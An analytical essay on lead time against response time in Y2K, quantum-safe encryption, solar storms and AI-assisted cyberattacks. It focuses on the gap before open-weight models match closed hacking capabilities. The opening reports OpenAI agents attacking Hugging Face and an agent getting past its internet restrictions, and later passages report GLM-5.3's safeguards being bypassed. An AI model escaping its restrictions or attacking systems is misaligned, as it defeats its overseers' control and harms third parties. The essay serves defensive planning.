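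### Whether the warnings worked

People who think the warnings worked can point to how quickly developers responded. Anthropic stopped its tests within two days of another company's announcement. OpenAI delayed training, withdrew a model from its release schedule and let outsiders study an embarrassing failure. No government forced OpenAI to take these steps, and all of them cost it money in a competitive market. The delay may be continuing. Inc. Russia describes uncertainty over the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI has not confirmed any link to the incidents.

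The opposite reading is that the warnings failed because they led to few binding measures. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September another of its agents got past its internet restrictions. The company caught it quickly and stopped the run, which is an improvement on May, but OpenAI's summer repairs were supposed to prevent this kind of behaviour.

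The first reading is right about the speed of the response, and the second is right about how easily companies can reverse it. Both leave out how much depended on OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Without it, Anthropic might not have looked for its own intrusions, and Irregular and Google might not have learned of theirs. A developer that now finds a similar incident knows that OpenAI faced subpoenas and a lawsuit after its announcement, while Google kept quiet for seven weeks and has so far faced nothing comparable. Those legal actions may be justified, but they give companies a reason to disclose less next time unless the law also penalizes silence.

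## Whether the warning lasts longer than the response takes

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and needed only hours to stop them. But governments need about eight years to develop a new encryption standard, and a power company may wait more than two years for a large transformer. In those cases, people who act the day a warning arrives can still finish too late.

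| Case | Lead time | Response time | What had to exist before the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 problem | Decades, with a known date | Several years in a large organisation | People who could read and repair old programs |
| Quantum computer that breaks codes | Unknown | About eight years to develop a substitute, and perhaps as long again to install it | Substitute algorithms, and software that can switch to them |
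| Severe solar storm | Minutes to about three days | Minutes to change how the grid runs, over two years to replace a transformer | Procedures and spare transformers |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Roughly four to seven months | Weeks to write a repair, then months until most users install it | Maintainers, and a quick way to deliver updates |

### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. The American programmer Bob Bemer published warnings about this in 1971 and 1979. Most organisations left the problem until the 1990s. They had expected to replace the programs long before 2000, but many were still running as the date approached.

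Programs that handled future dates ran into the year 2000 problem early. The US Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989, after one of its programs could not handle repayment dates beyond 1999. In 1997 a Michigan grocer, Produce Palace, sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. On 28 December 1999 thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they checked dates four days ahead. These failures were nearly ideal warnings for planners because each did limited damage, showed exactly what was wrong and left no doubt about when the rest would follow.

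Fixing the year 2000 problem was simple in principle but very slow. An organisation had to list its programs, find every date in them, correct the code and test it. In a 1997 guide, the US General Accounting Office warned that testing alone might take more than a year and use half of the money. An agency with three years of work had to start by the end of 1996 to finish before 2000, however good its warning was.

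Many programmers saved time by *windowing*, which kept the two-digit years but made the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. This created another deadline, and some of these programs failed in January 2020. A similar deadline falls on 19 January 2038, when computers that count seconds from 1970 in a 32-bit number will reach the largest value it can hold. A lift controller or factory machine installed today could still be in use then.

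The market research firm IDC estimated that the repairs cost about $308 billion worldwide, including $134 billion in the United States before 2000. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent little and had no more trouble than anyone else. The Australian economist John Quiggin added in 2005 that many small businesses and schools had also done almost nothing and suffered no great harm. He thought a policy of *fix on failure*, repairing things only after they break, would have been cheaper for much of the economy.

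In early 2000, a US Senate committee and the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which coordinated national efforts, both tried to explain why countries that started Y2K repairs late had few failures. They concluded that these countries mainly benefited from everyone else's work. Software companies corrected their products for all customers, and late starters could copy methods and tools that others had paid to develop. Countries such as Russia also relied less on computers.

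This explanation seems right for standard software, so comparing countries can't show what would have happened if nobody had spent anything. The explanation works less well for Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. Some of the spending elsewhere was probably wasted, especially the money spent on checking equipment that hardly used dates.

Whether fix on failure works also depends on how many things fail at once. Suppose a company can repair two programs a week. If 20 fail at scattered times over a year, it can easily keep up. If all 20 fail on the same morning, the last will be out of use for ten weeks. A small shop with one faulty till could wait until it failed to fix it, but a bank with thousands of connected programs could not.

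Somebody also has to notice the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them wrongly received low-risk results from its screening test for Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May. The computer never crashed, so a hospital watching only for breakdowns would have missed the error.

### Mosca's inequality

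The quantum threat to encryption has no date, and its damage can begin before anyone builds the machine. A spy can record encrypted messages today, keep them and decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, summarised the resulting deadline in an inequality. Data are exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Here *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years an organisation needs to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *z* is how many years it will be until somebody has a machine that can break current encryption.

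Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 8 and the machine arrives in 12. A record it sends under the old encryption in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but a spy who kept a copy can read it from year 12, six years too soon. The hospital may overlook this risk because its migration finishes four years before the machine arrives.

In this example, records sent today are safe because they won't need protection after year 10. Records the hospital sends between year 2 and year 8 are exposed. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to finish in two years or have started six years ago.

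The exposure varies greatly with how long a secret has to last. In every row of the table, the migration takes 8 years and the machine arrives in 12 years.

| Years the data must stay secret | *x* + *y* − *z* | What a spy who kept copies could read while it still mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0 | Nothing |
| 10 | 6 | Data sent from year 2 to year 8 |
| 20 | 16 | Data sent from eight years ago until year 8 |

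Part of the damage to the 20-year secrets is already done, because migration can't protect data that has already been recorded. How many of the 10-year secrets are exposed depends largely on which systems the hospital migrates first. If it still takes eight years to migrate everything but moves the systems with 10-year secrets in the first two years, it exposes none of those secrets. Mosca's formula has a single migration time, *y*, so a planner who applies it once to a whole organisation could easily miss this.

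Someone forging an electronic signature needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Old signatures on everyday transactions therefore usually don't matter, and it is generally enough to switch to safe signatures before the computer arrives. The exceptions are devices with a built-in key for checking software updates. If a satellite or an electricity meter will be in service for 20 years and nobody can change its key, its owner has to choose a safe one before deploying it.

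Planners can measure *x* and *y*, but *z* is mostly guesswork, because estimates of the machine required have changed abruptly and may one day stop being published. Despite this uncertainty, the inequality shows that waiting for a clear sign of the machine is the wrong policy for long-lived secrets, because by then they will have been exposed for years.

### Substitutes made in advance

Replacing an algorithm is slow even when a better one is available. The hash function SHA-2 came out in 2001, some years before anyone announced a theoretical attack on its predecessor, SHA-1. That warning came more than a decade before researchers announced the first SHA-1 collision, but Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only a month before the announcement, in January 2017.

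Replacing SHA-1 would have taken even longer if SHA-2 had not already existed. The attacks on SHA-1 made cryptographers worry about SHA-2, which has a similar design, so NIST announced a public competition for another hash function in November 2007. It received 64 entries, chose a design called Keccak in October 2012 and published it as SHA-3 in August 2015. Nobody has broken SHA-2, so most users have never needed SHA-3. SHA-3 remains a reserve, and its internal structure is different enough that one discovery is unlikely to break both.

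NIST took about as long to standardize encryption that resists quantum computers. It asked for proposals in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The main one for agreeing on secret keys, ML-KEM, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, so an advance in attacking lattices would probably not break it. HQC is the backup because it needs more data and computing power. NIST planned to publish the final HQC standard in 2027.

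If somebody broke ML-KEM as suddenly as SIKE fell, the lead time would be zero. Without a backup, eight years of work on a substitute would then have to begin. With HQC, programs would just need to switch algorithms. That is quick only if they already support HQC and can change algorithms without a rebuild, a property that engineers call *cryptographic agility*.

Most browsers and websites that use ML-KEM combine it with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. This gives them another protection that works without any warning.

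Governments have set deadlines for the migration. In November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the most common forms of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The EU's 2025 roadmap asks for high-risk systems to be migrated by the end of 2030. In March 2026, Google set itself an earlier target of 2029.

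Some of these dates look late under Mosca's inequality. If somebody uses the old encryption just before a 2035 deadline to send a message that must stay secret for 10 years, the encryption has to hold until 2045. The deadline is early enough for that message only if no hostile government has a quantum computer that can break the encryption before 2045. The dates around 2030 for high-risk systems are easier to defend, as long as organisations count long-lived secrets as high-risk.

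Progress in adopting encryption that resists quantum computers has been very uneven. The internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from people using its network already had this protection. The few companies that make most of the world's browsers and run many of its servers could switch through ordinary updates. But the certificates that prove a website's identity had hardly started to change. Web traffic is also a poor guide to progress on bank machines, factory controllers and other equipment that owners have to replace by hand.

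### Solar storms and transformers

A solar storm gives too little warning for anyone to build anything. It starts when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth and has occasionally taken less than 18 hours. Forecasters can see the cloud leave the Sun, but they can't tell how much harm it will do. That depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field, which they can measure only when the cloud passes monitoring spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A cloud travelling at 800 kilometres a second covers that distance in about 31 minutes, and one in a severe storm, travelling at 2,000 kilometres a second, takes about 12 minutes.

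The storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives slowly changing currents through the ground, and these currents enter the grid where transformers are grounded. Transformers are built for current that alternates 50 or 60 times a second, so a nearly steady current makes them overheat and lowers the voltage across the network. In March 1989 a storm shut down Québec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power, most of them for about nine hours.

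Half an hour is enough for some measures if operators have agreed on them beforehand. They can put lines that are out for maintenance back into service, start extra power stations and reduce the power flowing over long distances, so that the network can tolerate more disturbance. American rules require such procedures. In May 2024 forecasters warned a day ahead of what became the strongest storm in two decades. Operators prepared, and the storm caused no major blackout. However, the storm was considerably weaker than the worst on record, so it did not test the procedures to their limit.

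No warning of this kind gives enough time to replace a destroyed transformer. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. In 2021 the usual wait was about 50 weeks. Better spacecraft might one day lengthen the warning from half an hour to several days, but that would still be far shorter than the wait for a transformer.

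The 1989 storm also damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Its owners found a replacement left over from a cancelled plant in Washington State, and the reactor was running again about six weeks later. They were lucky, since nobody had kept the transformer for that purpose.

American utilities have since made more deliberate arrangements, including agreements to share spare transformers. In 2012 the government and several companies tested a transformer built in three parts that lorries could carry. They took it from St Louis to Houston and had it working in less than a week.

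Longer waits for new transformers leave utilities with fewer spares when a storm comes. Suppose a utility has 50 large transformers and keeps three spares, and one transformer fails every two years on average. If replacements take a year to arrive, there is about a 0.2% chance at any moment that more than three transformers are awaiting replacement. If they take two and a half years, the chance is about 4%. A utility that has kept its stock at three spares since 2021 therefore has much less protection than it had then.

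Experts disagree about how many spare transformers a country needs for a geomagnetic storm. In 2008 the consultant John Kappenman estimated that an extreme storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk of permanent damage and leave 130 million people without power. After damage on that scale, the speed of recovery would depend almost entirely on how many spares were already in store. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that voltage would probably collapse before many transformers suffered serious damage. The blackout would then be wide but short, as it was in Québec, and good operating procedures would be the main preparation needed.

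Operators can also disconnect the most vulnerable transformers before the storm arrives. This could save the transformers, but it would mean deliberately causing a blackout, and somebody would have to order it within minutes on a forecast that might be wrong. An operator who first has to find out whether he is allowed to do it will run out of time, so legal authority, like spare transformers, needs to be in place beforehand.

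### The adaptation buffer

For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the warning is the first model with a dangerous skill. That model is usually expensive and under its developer's control. Cheaper models with the same skill follow, and eventually anyone can run one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, because people can use it to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

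Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of skill gets cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a particular skill away from criminals permanently would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large garden comes under suspicion. She would rather accept that the skill will spread and use the time before it does to train the owners of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan how to recover from large attacks.

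Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous skill before any model has it. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and does not expect it to apply to an AI system that escapes control.

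In 2026 the buffer for one such skill became measurable. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ho (2026) gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and also found a large advance in developing *exploits*, which are working methods of attacking a flaw.

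Anthropic's lead over other large developers was brief. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by mid-May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six. But both companies kept their models on their own computers, where they could monitor users and cut them off.

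For attackers, the more important date is the arrival of a comparable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, alter and run in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by pairing each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warns that the result doesn't show how quickly open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

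The length of the buffer depends on what counts as catching up. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due out by the end of that month. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If one completion counts as catching up, the buffer lasted less than four months. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, which suggests a delay of five months.

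Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds three times in ten. The difference may not matter much to an attacker, because even a one in ten chance on each of ten similar networks gives him a 65% chance of getting into at least one. This applies only to small networks with weak protection, since the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

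In the summer the head of technology at the security company Semgrep said that open models could find flaws but not turn them into exploits as Mythos did. "Nothing open-weight is close to that," he told SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming*. On 14 August the developer Z.ai announced the next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which went further than the one before. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

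By the end of September, Anthropic's researchers had concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but independent measurements support it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

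The release of GLM-5.3's weights was planned for a little under five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to twelve months. Z.ai's two-week delay added about a tenth to the time available to prepare, which is welcome but of little help to anyone who needed another year.

### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Users remain exposed to a flaw until a maintainer writes a repair and they install it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found so far were still unrepaired.

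Some maintainers moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox and delivered the fixes in a single release in April. However, much of the world's software has neither the paid engineers nor the automatic updates that Firefox has.

One example is PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 two security companies reported serious flaws they had found in it with the help of AI. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how details leaked before the repair was ready, volunteers did much of the work under great pressure, and the first repairs did not cover older versions that many sites still use. PHP's developers later issued minimal repairs for some of those versions.

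Attackers needed almost no time to start trying to use the flaws. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, according to *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a timeline from the security company Hacktron. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours, CNews reports in *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

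Most of these attempts seem to have failed. An exploit for the PHP flaws has to be adapted to each target, and Hacktron found that the best closed models could do this in hours, while the open models it tested could not do it. Confirmed break-ins were rare, though one campaign took control of 24 firewalls. For this skill, the buffer between closed and open models apparently still existed in October, and Hacktron expects it to shrink.

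### How long repairs take to reach users

Installing a repair is often the slowest step. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% remained after a year. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it used, yet it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Plex, a program for storing and sharing films, had free repairs for four flaws in early August 2026, but some users had still not installed them about 11 weeks later, when the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as under attack on 20 October. Hacktron notes that intruders were installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

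These delays use up much of a five-month buffer. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 days to write a repair, and it takes another 55 days for half of users to install it. Defenders then have to find the flaw by day 65 for half of users to be protected by day 150. If they find it later than that, most users will still be exposed when the attackers get their model.

A published repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox (2026)* reports an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave the AI model GLM-5.3 the changes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Within 12 to 48 hours the model had a working attack on each of six successive releases. Mozilla closed the hole after Epoch AI reported it. A much more expensive attempt on Google's Chrome failed, so a well-defended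 program can still resist attack, at least by this model.

At the pace in Verizon's figures, about 2.5% of users would have a repair after two days. If programs updated themselves and half of the users had each repair within a day, 75% would have it after two days. This suggests that the next buffer would be better used to speed up the delivery of repairs than to find as many flaws as possible, because faster delivery also protects people from the flaws that will keep turning up after the buffer ends. For most organisations this means dull work, such as the regular updates, access controls and record-keeping that AISI recommended after its April test.

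The AI researcher Nathan Lambert at first doubted that the buffer mattered. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been an open model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without a disaster. By the end of the month he was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still expects hard and expensive work rather than collapse, and he points out that an attacker needs several things to go right after finding a flaw. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would have to lure victims to a prepared website.

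The most alarming predictions have not come true so far. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months with a similar tool, so its first weeks can't show what effect an open model would have had in April. A few weeks is also a short test, because criminals need time to learn a new tool. Attackers tried to exploit the October flaws immediately but rarely succeeded, which is some evidence for each side.

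A defender also has to know what to repair. The confirmed attacks on PHP were against firewalls, and few firewall owners knew that the management page ran on PHP. Organisations had the same difficulty in the 1990s, when they first had to find out which of their programs contained dates. An organisation needs months to compile a list of its software, though keeping the list up to date takes little work, and it had 45 minutes after the announcement on 21 October.
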